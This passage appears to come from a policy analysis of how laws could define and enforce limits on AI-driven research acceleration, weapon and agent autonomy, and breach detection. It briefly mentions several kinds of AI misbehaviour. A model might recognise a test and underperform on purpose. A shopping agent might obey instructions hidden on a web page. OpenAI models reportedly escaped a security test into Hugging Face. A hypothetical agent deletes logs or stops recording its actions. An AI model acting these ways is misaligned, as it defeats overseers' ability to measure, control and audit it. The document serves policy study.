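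The fullest public attempt to measure acceleration is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, staff surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 key employees, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length.

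The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against the other evidence, METR chose an overall estimate of 2, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

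METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If the causes simply add up, AI supplied 80 percentage points of the 100% increase in speed, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic would then break a law against doubling the pace of research, but not one against using AI to double it.

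The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. But further automation of research could already be speeding up progress in ways the index does not yet show. METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

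Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements, because Anthropic used its right to redact the assessment to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that explaining what drives the acceleration would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a public trial or a published regulatory decision. A court can seal evidence, but the public would then have to trust the verdict much as it now has to trust METR.

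If a statute had limited developers to twice their earlier pace, METR's figures could not have proved a breach, because both of its ranges start well below 2 and end well above it. The index could have supported a prosecution if the limit had been 1.4, which is below the lower end of the confidence interval. But Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. That change began when AI did little of the research, so a limit of 1.4 could have punished companies for a discovery that people made. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration did not appear on one of its four measures.

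### Several speeds for one company

Anthropic and METR between them produced a remarkable range of figures in 2026.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 times, August | Research with AI help and research without it |
| 1.7 times, the Haiku 5.5 system card | Recent and earlier progress |
| 1.9 times, METR in November | Recent and earlier progress, including newer unreleased models |
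| About 4 times, a March staff poll | Employees' own output with and without AI |
| About 12 times, staff polls in October | Employees' own productivity with and without AI |

The August figure comes from Anthropic's risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the figure of 12. A prosecutor seeking to charge Anthropic would quote the employees, and the company's lawyers would respond with the August report.

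The polls are the weakest of these. METR regarded the October answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and the polls were informal ones on Slack, a workplace messaging service. An employee can also finish a task 12 times faster without the company as a whole speeding up nearly as much. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, the wording of its questions and Anthropic's conclusions.

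Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. The definition is precise, but an inspector could not check whether a company meets it, because the choice is hypothetical.

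An experiment would be better than a poll. Researchers could time the same developers on some tasks with AI and on others without it. METR has run such trials but found that they were becoming unreliable (METR, 2026). The results leave out the people who benefit most, because some developers now decline to take part or hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI.

### What counts as AI's share of the work

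AI's share of the work depends on what is counted, even though it seems simpler to measure than how much AI speeds people up. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its new code, counting only lines merged into the company's production software. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Under a legal limit of 85%, the company could be in compliance or in violation depending on which files it counts.

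Writing code is also only part of research. A National Law Review article reports that the same company's model led 26% of internal research and development tasks by August 2026. Both figures can be true because a person can choose the experiment and judge the result while Claude writes nearly all the code.

The amount of code is no better a guide to speed. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at METR could produce, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

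Neither count measures judgement, which matters most to anyone worried about losing control of the research. Anthropic tried to test judgement by asking Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. The company chose both sets deliberately, so a regulator can't use either result to estimate what share of good decisions AI now makes.

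### What researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers whether the law should limit the automation of their work. They invited 182 and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

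They were nevertheless divided about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems. One researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was complying. A former frontier researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

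The most important objection for drafting came from a forecasting researcher, who said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Nobody can test directly for a loss of control, so a drafter has to choose something testable that usually comes before it, and each choice misses part of the danger.

In the interviews, a researcher at a nonprofit proposed as a milestone an AI system that could train a model with 7 billion parameters entirely on its own. An inspector could check this by reading logs for an afternoon. But a model that size is small, and a system might train one by following published instructions, which would break a law using this milestone without endangering anybody. A system that discovered how to make frontier training ten times cheaper, but left the training itself to people, would be legal even though it had done far more to accelerate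 AI.

Thresholds also become outdated. Another frontier researcher predicted that developers might pass a threshold that sounds alarming now and find it was "not that big of a deal". A legislator in 2023 might well have set the limit at the point where AI writes most of a company's code. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's researchers still choose the goals.

The study is more useful for these arguments than for the share of participants who held each view. Ten of the participants came through referrals and personal contacts, one author did most of the analysis, and the interviews took place before the accidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

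Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. The most common suggestions included mandatory reports on how far AI research is automated and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. A flawed definition does less harm in a reporting rule than in a ban, because it leads to a misleading figure rather than a prison sentence. But a reporting rule still needs a definition, or one company will report 80% and another 26% for the same work.

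### Six limits applied to one laboratory

Tarn is a hypothetical laboratory with 500 researchers and 100,000 AI chips. It finishes a new model every 120 days and immediately uses it to help build the next one. The table applies six possible limits to Tarn.

| Type of limit | Wording | Tarn's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No model may complete more than 50 of 100 set AI research tasks | 46 | Legal, within the margin of error |
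| Measured speed-up | No more than twice the 2024 rate of progress on a named index | 24 points in the past year, 14 in 2024 | Legal, at 1.7 times |
| Share of work | AI may do no more than half of the research | 85% of code, 30% of tasks | Illegal by code, legal by tasks |
| Human approval | A qualified researcher must approve each training run above 10^24 operations | 40 runs a year, all signed | Legal |
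| Waiting period | No use of a new model to build the next for 75 days | No wait | Illegal |
| Input cap | No more than 5% of chips for AI that does AI research | 12,000 chips, or 12% | Illegal |

Tarn is the same company in every row, so a legislature that chose the wording would also be choosing whether Tarn was a criminal.

### Limits on capability and speed

A great advantage of a capability test is that a regulator with access to the model can run it without relying on the company's own figures. But Tarn's result of 46 doesn't establish that its model is under the limit. With only 100 tasks, chance alone gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. If the model also scored 46% on 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 3 points, which would be enough to show that Tarn was under the limit.

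Adding more tasks to a test would not settle whether they are the right tasks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that the measure's margin of error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. When METR later tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which was near the most its tests could measure. Congress would have to keep replacing any test it wrote into statute, and it is poorly suited to doing that.

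Like any capability limit, this one would catch harmless uses, such as a university's physics research. Tarn could evade it by testing the model with poor tools or too little computing time. The model might also recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. An evaluator inside the company could check the tools, but would find it harder to tell whether the model was performing below its ability.

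A limit on measured speed-up depends much more on what Tarn discloses. Its index score rose by 24 points in the past year, compared with 14 points in 2024. If Tarn also had an unreleased model that brought the rise to 29 points, the ratio would be 2.1 instead of 1.7, and Tarn would be over the limit. Similarly, METR said its estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's 1.7 because it included newer models. A statute would have to require scores for every model, including half-trained ones, and Tarn could still delay a test until the new year.

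This limit would wrongly apply to a weak laboratory that was catching up. A start-up that adopted published methods could improve five times as fast as before and still be years behind everyone else.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) contains about as careful a definition as a drafter could hope for. It asks forecasters whether, in some two-year period, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts both the computation used and the improvements in method that make each operation achieve more. Even so, some forecasters seem to have understood the question differently. An inspector would also have to wait until the end of the two years to be sure of a breach, and by then the models would already exist.

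### Limits on AI's share and on training without approval

Tarn holds the records needed to enforce a limit on AI's share of the work, mainly its code history and project-tracking system. It also decides what counts as a task. In a typical month it completes 1,000 research tasks, of which AI leads 300. If the law allowed 25%, Tarn could split each of the 700 tasks led by people in two. AI would then lead 300 tasks out of 1,700, or about 18%, even though everyone was doing the same work as before.

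The company could also have an employee type the first instruction for each project and record her as its leader. A regulator could write rules about what counts as leading, but they would soon become long and complicated. The limit would also treat AI that tidied up old code or fixed spelling mistakes in the documentation the same as AI that designed a new model. Exceeding the limit would be a poor basis for a crime, but requiring companies to report the share would still be worthwhile, because a rise from 30% to 70% under unchanged definitions would give a regulator useful information.

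Requiring human approval for each training run avoids the counting. The National Law Review article calls for such approval, and a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote, calls for it before any AI improves itself. An inspector would compare a list of training runs with a list of signatures. A jury can understand a missing signature, and an executive can easily know in advance what the law requires.

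But a signature can mean very little. Suppose a careful review of one large run takes 30 hours. Reviewing Tarn's 40 large runs would take 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job, so Tarn has no good excuse for approving them unread. But AI also designs and interprets 5,000 small experiments a year, which determine what goes into the large runs. Reviewing those at two hours each would take 10,000 hours, or five or six people. If the law covers only the large runs, a researcher may approve a plan whose assumptions all came from AI, with no practical way to tell whether it is sound.

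Anthropic has found that human review of code has become a bottleneck, so companies will be tempted to make approval quicker. Tarn could also divide a run into several parts, each below 10^24 operations, unless the law counted them together. The limit restricts very little that it shouldn't. Its main drawback would be paperwork for large but routine runs, such as retraining a translation model.

### Waiting periods and caps

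If all work on the next model stops during a wait, the wait adds its full length to the development cycle. Tarn's 120-day cycle allows about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). A 75-day wait, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed, lengthens the cycle to 195 days and cuts the number to about 1.9. A 60-day wait would allow about 2.0, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow about 2.7.

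In practice Tarn's researchers would keep working with the previous model. Let r be the speed of their work during the wait, as a share of its speed with the new model:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (120 + 75 × (1 − r))

If the older model lets them work at half speed, r is 0.5 and Tarn completes about 2.3 generations a year. If it lets them work at 80% of full speed, Tarn completes 2.7, so the wait slows it only slightly. The effect is largest when each new model is much better at research than the last, which is also when a pause to examine the new model is most valuable.

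A wait also has a larger effect as research accelerates. If Tarn learned to build a model in 60 days instead of 120, it could produce about 6.1 generations a year without a wait but only 2.7 with a full stop of 75 days. The faster build time would double Tarn's yearly output without the wait, but increase it by less than 50% with the wait.

Tarn would hold the logs that show which model worked on which project and when, and an embedded evaluator could compare them with the date on which training ended. That date can be hard to determine because developers often keep training a model after they first use it. Tarn could also release ten small upgrades and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the one before. Or it could have the new model write instructions or training examples for the old one, which would then use them to do the forbidden work. The statute would have to count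 that as using the new model.

The wait would delay some useful work. If the new model were especially good at finding dangerous faults in the next one, Tarn could not use it for that until day 76, unless the law exempted safety research. An exemption would help, but it would also give Tarn a reason to label as much of its work as possible as safety research.

Outsiders have the best evidence for checking caps on inputs. Cloud companies know how many chips they rent out, and electricity suppliers know how much power a data centre uses, so Tarn could not easily hide half its hardware. It is harder for outsiders to see what Tarn does with each chip. To comply with the 5% cap, Tarn would have to move 7,000 of its 12,000 research chips to other work, but it could instead move them only on paper by calling the agents "product engineers".

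It also matters which input the law limits. METR found that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that limiting that growth might not have slowed it. A cap on the chips that run AI researchers targets the cause more directly. Forethought, a research organisation, says the two main obstacles to runaway progress are limited computing power and the months it takes to train each generation, but it thinks better methods could get round both. If Tarn's agents became 2.4 times as efficient, its 5,000 permitted chips would do the work of the original 12,000, and the regulator would have to lower the cap to have the same effect. The cap would restrict agents looking for security flaws in Tarn's models as much as agents making those models more powerful.

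### Crimes and adjustable limits

Approval requirements, waiting periods and input caps are the best candidates for criminal penalties because a manager can know before acting whether a training run has a signature, whether 75 days have passed and how many chips a team is using. Legislators would still have to define a training run and a new model carefully, but they would not have to define acceleration. But the forecasting researcher's objection applies strongly here. A signature, a date and a chip count are easy to verify largely because they are only indirectly related to the danger, and a company could comply with all three rules while its research sped up.

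Capability tests and measures of speed track the danger more directly, but they are too uncertain to justify sending anyone to prison. An agency could use them to decide how strict the other limits should be. Suppose Congress set the wait at 60 days and let CAISI extend it to 90 if a model passed more than half of a current set of research tasks. Tarn's score of 46, with a margin of error of 10 points, would justify further testing during the 60 days Tarn already had to wait. If the second test put the model over the limit, the company would have to wait another 30 days, and it would commit a crime only if it used the model before the wait ended.

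The agency would need much better data than it can get today. In a July note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) called the effect of more capable models on the rate of improvement in AI methods the most uncertain relationship in its model, and said developers could release more relevant data. METR's later assessment covers only Anthropic. To hold every developer to a multiple of its earlier pace, a regulator would first need to know what that pace was for each one.

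## Can "acting autonomously" be defined precisely enough to enforce?

Autonomy, like research acceleration, comes in degrees. A drafter can measure it by how many steps a system takes without approval, what it can access, and whether anyone can stop it or reverse its actions. Systems often rank high on one of these measures and low on another. An agent that sorts a family's 40,000 photographs overnight takes thousands of steps without approval, but it works in one folder, and the family can undo the changes from a backup. A bank transfer takes an agent only one step, but the money may be impossible to recover. A law that counted only steps would restrict the photo-sorting agent but not the one making the transfer.

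### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

American defence officials have been defining autonomy in weapons for more than a decade. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
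- An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt before it does unacceptable damage.

These definitions are fairly clear, because an investigator can usually find out who selected a target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Tan also has some doubt about very broad targets, such as any armoured vehicle, but the Directive's glossary explicitly rules out general classes of target.

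The Directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that their design leave the people in charge of them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. The think tank CNAS (2023) called this phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, but the Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 revision again left it unexplained. The vagueness is deliberate. Tan reports that in 2016 American diplomats told the UN that the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates.

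They had a point, because the crew of a warship may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile with no civilians nearby, while the operator of a drone over a town may have an hour and thousands of civilians to consider. If a person had to approve every shot, the ship might sink. But a commander who reads the phrase learns very little about what it forbids. The phrase also applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can satisfy it even if nobody exercises much judgment in a particular strike. A separate clause requires the people who use the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

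The Directive's procedure is much more precise. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against certain attacks do not need this review, provided they fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. An inspector can check for these approvals without deciding what "appropriate" means.

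The Directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. It also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the Directive does not apply to the CIA, which has helped operate armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Sen. Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month,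 according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which cites the Washington Post.

Other official decisions suggest which way the revision may go. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In September, American and Russian diplomats removed a UN draft's requirement that a person verify targets chosen by AI, RTVI reports. Later that month, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. OpenAI's contract bases its weapons limits on Pentagon policy, so a looser Directive might also loosen the contract, depending on which version of the Directive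 the clause refers to.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Sen. Elissa Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, would write limits on the Pentagon's use of AI into law. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), describes three prohibited uses, but the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), contains one outright prohibition and two conditional permissions.

The prohibition on using AI to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon has no exceptions. It is easy to understand but narrow. An AI system that analysed radar signals and alerted the president to incoming missiles would not be carrying out a launch, even if the president ordered one based on its analysis.

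The second limit lets the Pentagon use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States only with an "individualized, articulable legal basis". An analyst with evidence that a particular man was passing secrets to a foreign government could use AI to trace his movements. She could not use it to search a million location histories for suspicious people. This would be true even if the department had bought the data lawfully, because the limit applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". Requiring a legal basis for each person avoids the dispute over what counts as "mass" surveillance. The bill also forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the Constitution protects. An agency could get around this ban by claiming a second purpose, such as managing traffic at a protest, but it would still need a legal basis for each person it tracked.

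The third limit concerns lethal force by autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's contract terms prohibited outright. The bill allows it with "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", borrowing the Directive's vague phrase without defining it. But it also requires other uses of AI in these weapons to follow the Directive "dated January 25, 2023". The Pentagon could not loosen this requirement by rewriting the Directive, because the statute would still refer to the old version.

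The defence secretary could waive the third limit for up to a year at a time, but could not delegate the decision. The secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Congress would have to receive the certification within five days.

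The comparison with people would be hard to validate, according to a summary on congress.wiki. If a weapon makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the weapon is no worse than human operators, the Pentagon would need 150 flawless trials if the operators make the wrong decision 2% of the time, and 3,000 if they do so 0.1% of the time. The test is therefore easiest to pass on the tasks that people do worst. For a job that people have never done, such as directing 500 drones at once, there may be no human error rate to compare with.

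S. 4113 has not advanced since it was introduced in March. The Senate's draft defence bill has similar limits and also relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The final defence bill had not been released by early December and may leave these limits out.

Another Senate bill, S. 4656, would cover some of what the Directive leaves out. According to PolicyRisk, it would classify AI as "high-consequence" if it supports lethal targeting or has cyber effects outside the department's systems. Before using such a system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed minimum testing and had documented limits, controls for its operators, and logs. An official can check most of these without having to define human judgment.

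### Off switches and inventories for civilian agents

The two main House bills on civilian agents are the AI Kill Switch Act, which is about whether anyone can stop a system, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which is mostly about knowing which agents exist and what they can access. Neither bill sets a maximum level of autonomy, and Congress has not passed either one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the model down. The duty would apply to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step. An appeal would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost $20 million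 a day.

Some covered incidents are easy to identify, such as when a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Others are defined much more broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers a shopping agent that follows instructions hidden on a web page and orders the wrong printer. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a model that obtains its own weights (the numbers produced by training), but it does not limit the definition to them. It does require any order issued in response to an incident to be proportionate, so a mistaken purchase should not lead to a shutdown.

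The bill could also miss the kind of accident that made it topical, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing". The bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters may not have considered an escape from a test.

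Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, doubts that anyone could shut down a system that had already escaped. That worry is fair if the model has copied itself to someone else's computers, but an off switch should work if the agent breaks into other systems while its model still runs on the developer's servers.

The bill would also fit badly with Trump's June memorandum, which, according to the White House, requires agencies to ensure that nobody can disable without prior approval an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer would need to be able to shut down its model for civilian customers but be unable to shut it down for the Pentagon without permission. Separate copies of the model would make this possible, but the bill has no exemption for military copies.

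The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that use AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Representative Gottheimer's office, the standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor what they do and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while the standards would be guidance for everyone else.

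An inventory is a modest but useful requirement, because a company cannot supervise an agent it does not know about. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which may gain business from the standards. Infoblox, whose business is the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system. The standards may still be a good idea, but these interests are a reason for the institute to consult people who would not profit from them.

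### A wholesaler's agent

Suppose a kitchen-equipment wholesaler gives an agent access to its bank account and its database of 30,000 customers so that the agent can pay suppliers' invoices, answer customers' questions and keep the records. The Kill Switch Act would place duties on the model's developer but not on the wholesaler. The Stop Rogue AI Act's standards could help the wholesaler track the agent but would not specify which payments the agent may make.

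A legislature could require "meaningful human oversight", the phrase the SAFE AI Act uses for frontier developers. Or it could write specific rules, such as bans on deleting audit logs and on external transfers without explicit authorisation.

| What happens | Meaningful human oversight | No unauthorised external transfer | No deletion of audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a forged invoice for $48,000 | Probably a breach, if nobody checks large payments | Breach | Not covered |
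| It emails the customer database to an outside marketing firm | Probably a breach | Breach, if "transfer" includes data | Not covered |
| It destroys the customer database while tidying it | Probably a breach | Not covered | Not covered |
| It deletes its logs to free disk space | Possibly a breach | Not covered | Breach |
| It stops recording some of its actions | Possibly a breach | Not covered | Not covered |
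| A clerk approves the forged invoice without reading it | Probably a breach | No breach | Not covered |

The general duty could reach every case in the table, including cases nobody foresaw. But the wholesaler cannot tell beforehand whether checking ten payments a week would be enough, and two judges might disagree afterwards. The wholesaler knows what to do under the specific rules, but they don't cover the destroyed database or the unrecorded actions. A legislature could add rules against irreversible deletion and incomplete logs, but other gaps would probably appear later.

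Even a specific rule needs careful wording. If "explicit authorisation" includes a standing permission for any payment under $5,000, the agent could pay the fraudster in ten instalments of $4,800. If every payment needs its own permission, the agent must wait for a clerk before paying the electricity bill. A better standing permission would cover payments to named suppliers, at known bank accounts, up to a monthly limit.

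The wholesaler can also build specific rules into software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes an "execution gate", a control that every consequential action must pass before it takes effect. The gate would block a payment to an unknown account even if a forged email had led the agent to treat the payment as genuine. Nobody has built or tested this design. It also concerns "externally consequential" actions, so it might not stop an agent from destroying the wholesaler's own database.

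The Pentagon has shown that an approval rule can be specific. Since 8 September, its software teams have needed human review and approval for AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams still have to decide which functions are critical, but that is easier than deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

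The specific rules are therefore better suited to fines, and the general duty to compensating someone for harm that no rule anticipated.

### When approval becomes a formality

A common objection to requiring human approval is that if decisions come too fast, a person may approve everything, like a clerk who approves a forged invoice without reading it. The rule would then mainly give the company someone to blame.

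Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 200 payments a day and a careful check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 33 hours, so a single clerk would have to approve some without a careful check. If the law required approval only for new bank accounts and payments above $10,000, and there were 15 of these a day, the checks would take two and a half hours. The objection is strongest against rules that require approval for everything. A drafter can answer much of it by requiring approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

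The same calculation applies to weapons. RTVI cites a Washington Post report that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. Forty officers working around the clock would have had almost an hour for each target, while two would have had less than three minutes. To judge whether approval was a formality, an investigator would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and what evidence they saw.

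More time for review may not be enough. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that systems under nominal human supervision still influence choices "in subtle but decisive ways". An officer who sees only the targets the software selected, and only the evidence supporting each one, may review them slowly and still agree with nearly all of them. To address this, the Directive requires training and displays that operators can readily understand, but neither guarantees that an officer will disagree when he should.

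A company or an army can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The wholesaler could likewise plant 20 forged invoices a month among the real ones. If the clerk caught 18, the company could place some trust in her approvals, but if she caught three, it would have good evidence that its oversight was not meaningful. A regulator could set a minimum score for such tests.

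The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, by contrast, suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Sometimes there is no time for human approval, as when dozens of missiles approach a ship. But people can still decide beforehand where the defensive system may operate, what it may fire at and when to switch it on.

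Limits set in advance can go out of date, as they do when Tan's tank formation scatters. The Directive sensibly requires a weapon to break off an attack or ask for further instructions if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A civilian law could require the same of the wholesaler's agent. If a regular supplier wrote that its bank details had changed, the agent would have to stop and ask a person before it paid.

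## Can breaches be found and stopped in time?

Suppose a developer's contract bars the Pentagon from using its model to track Americans, and an analyst uses the model to track the organisers of a protest. The contract protects the organisers only if someone discovers the tracking, stops it and penalises it in a way that deters the next analyst. A statutory ban would require the same steps, but public bodies have some tools for carrying them out that a supplier lacks.

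### What the developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log every request. It cannot see the requests made to a copy it supplies to a classified network, which has no link to the public internet and is open only to people with security clearances. Anthropic was in this position at the Pentagon. Getting clearances for a few engineers would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer who found the analyst's requests in a log could not describe them to a company lawyer who had no clearance.

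The developer can see even less of how its model is used if the military gets it through another company's platform, such as Palantir's, because the platform company or the Pentagon then holds the records. The developer can negotiate a right to inspect the platform's logs, but its contract with the platform company does not bind the Pentagon, which could refuse to release them. The developer may never learn of a breach unless someone leaks it.

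A statute would not give a civilian regulator access to a classified network, but Congress can rely on people who already have access. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have staff with security clearances and a legal right to see records, and congressional committees can question officials in secret.

### Incident reports

The usual way to learn of a problem with civilian AI is to require the company to report it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) divide a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if the company fails to send it. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found set both a deadline and a penalty.

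The draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June has all four parts, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and could face daily fines for failing to do so. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so a company that waits ten days cannot know whether it has broken the law. Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that a duty with no fixed period has no point at which a company can breach it, but a court could still decide that three months was undue.

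Defining which incidents must be reported is harder than setting a deadline for reporting them. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice a breach. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had got onto the internet. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report, so a regulator there might learn of a similar incident about four weeks after it began. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would shorten that delay by two weeks, but shortening it further would require better monitoring inside the company.

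Some breaches produce no incident. If the law let AI do half of a company's research and the company let it do 90%, a year might pass without any visible problem. A regulator would then depend on insiders or inspectors to learn of the breach. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model. The June draft in Congress would protect American whistleblowers. Anyone whose employer retaliated would be entitled to reinstatement and twice the lost pay, with interest.

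### Who pays the evaluators, and what they may see

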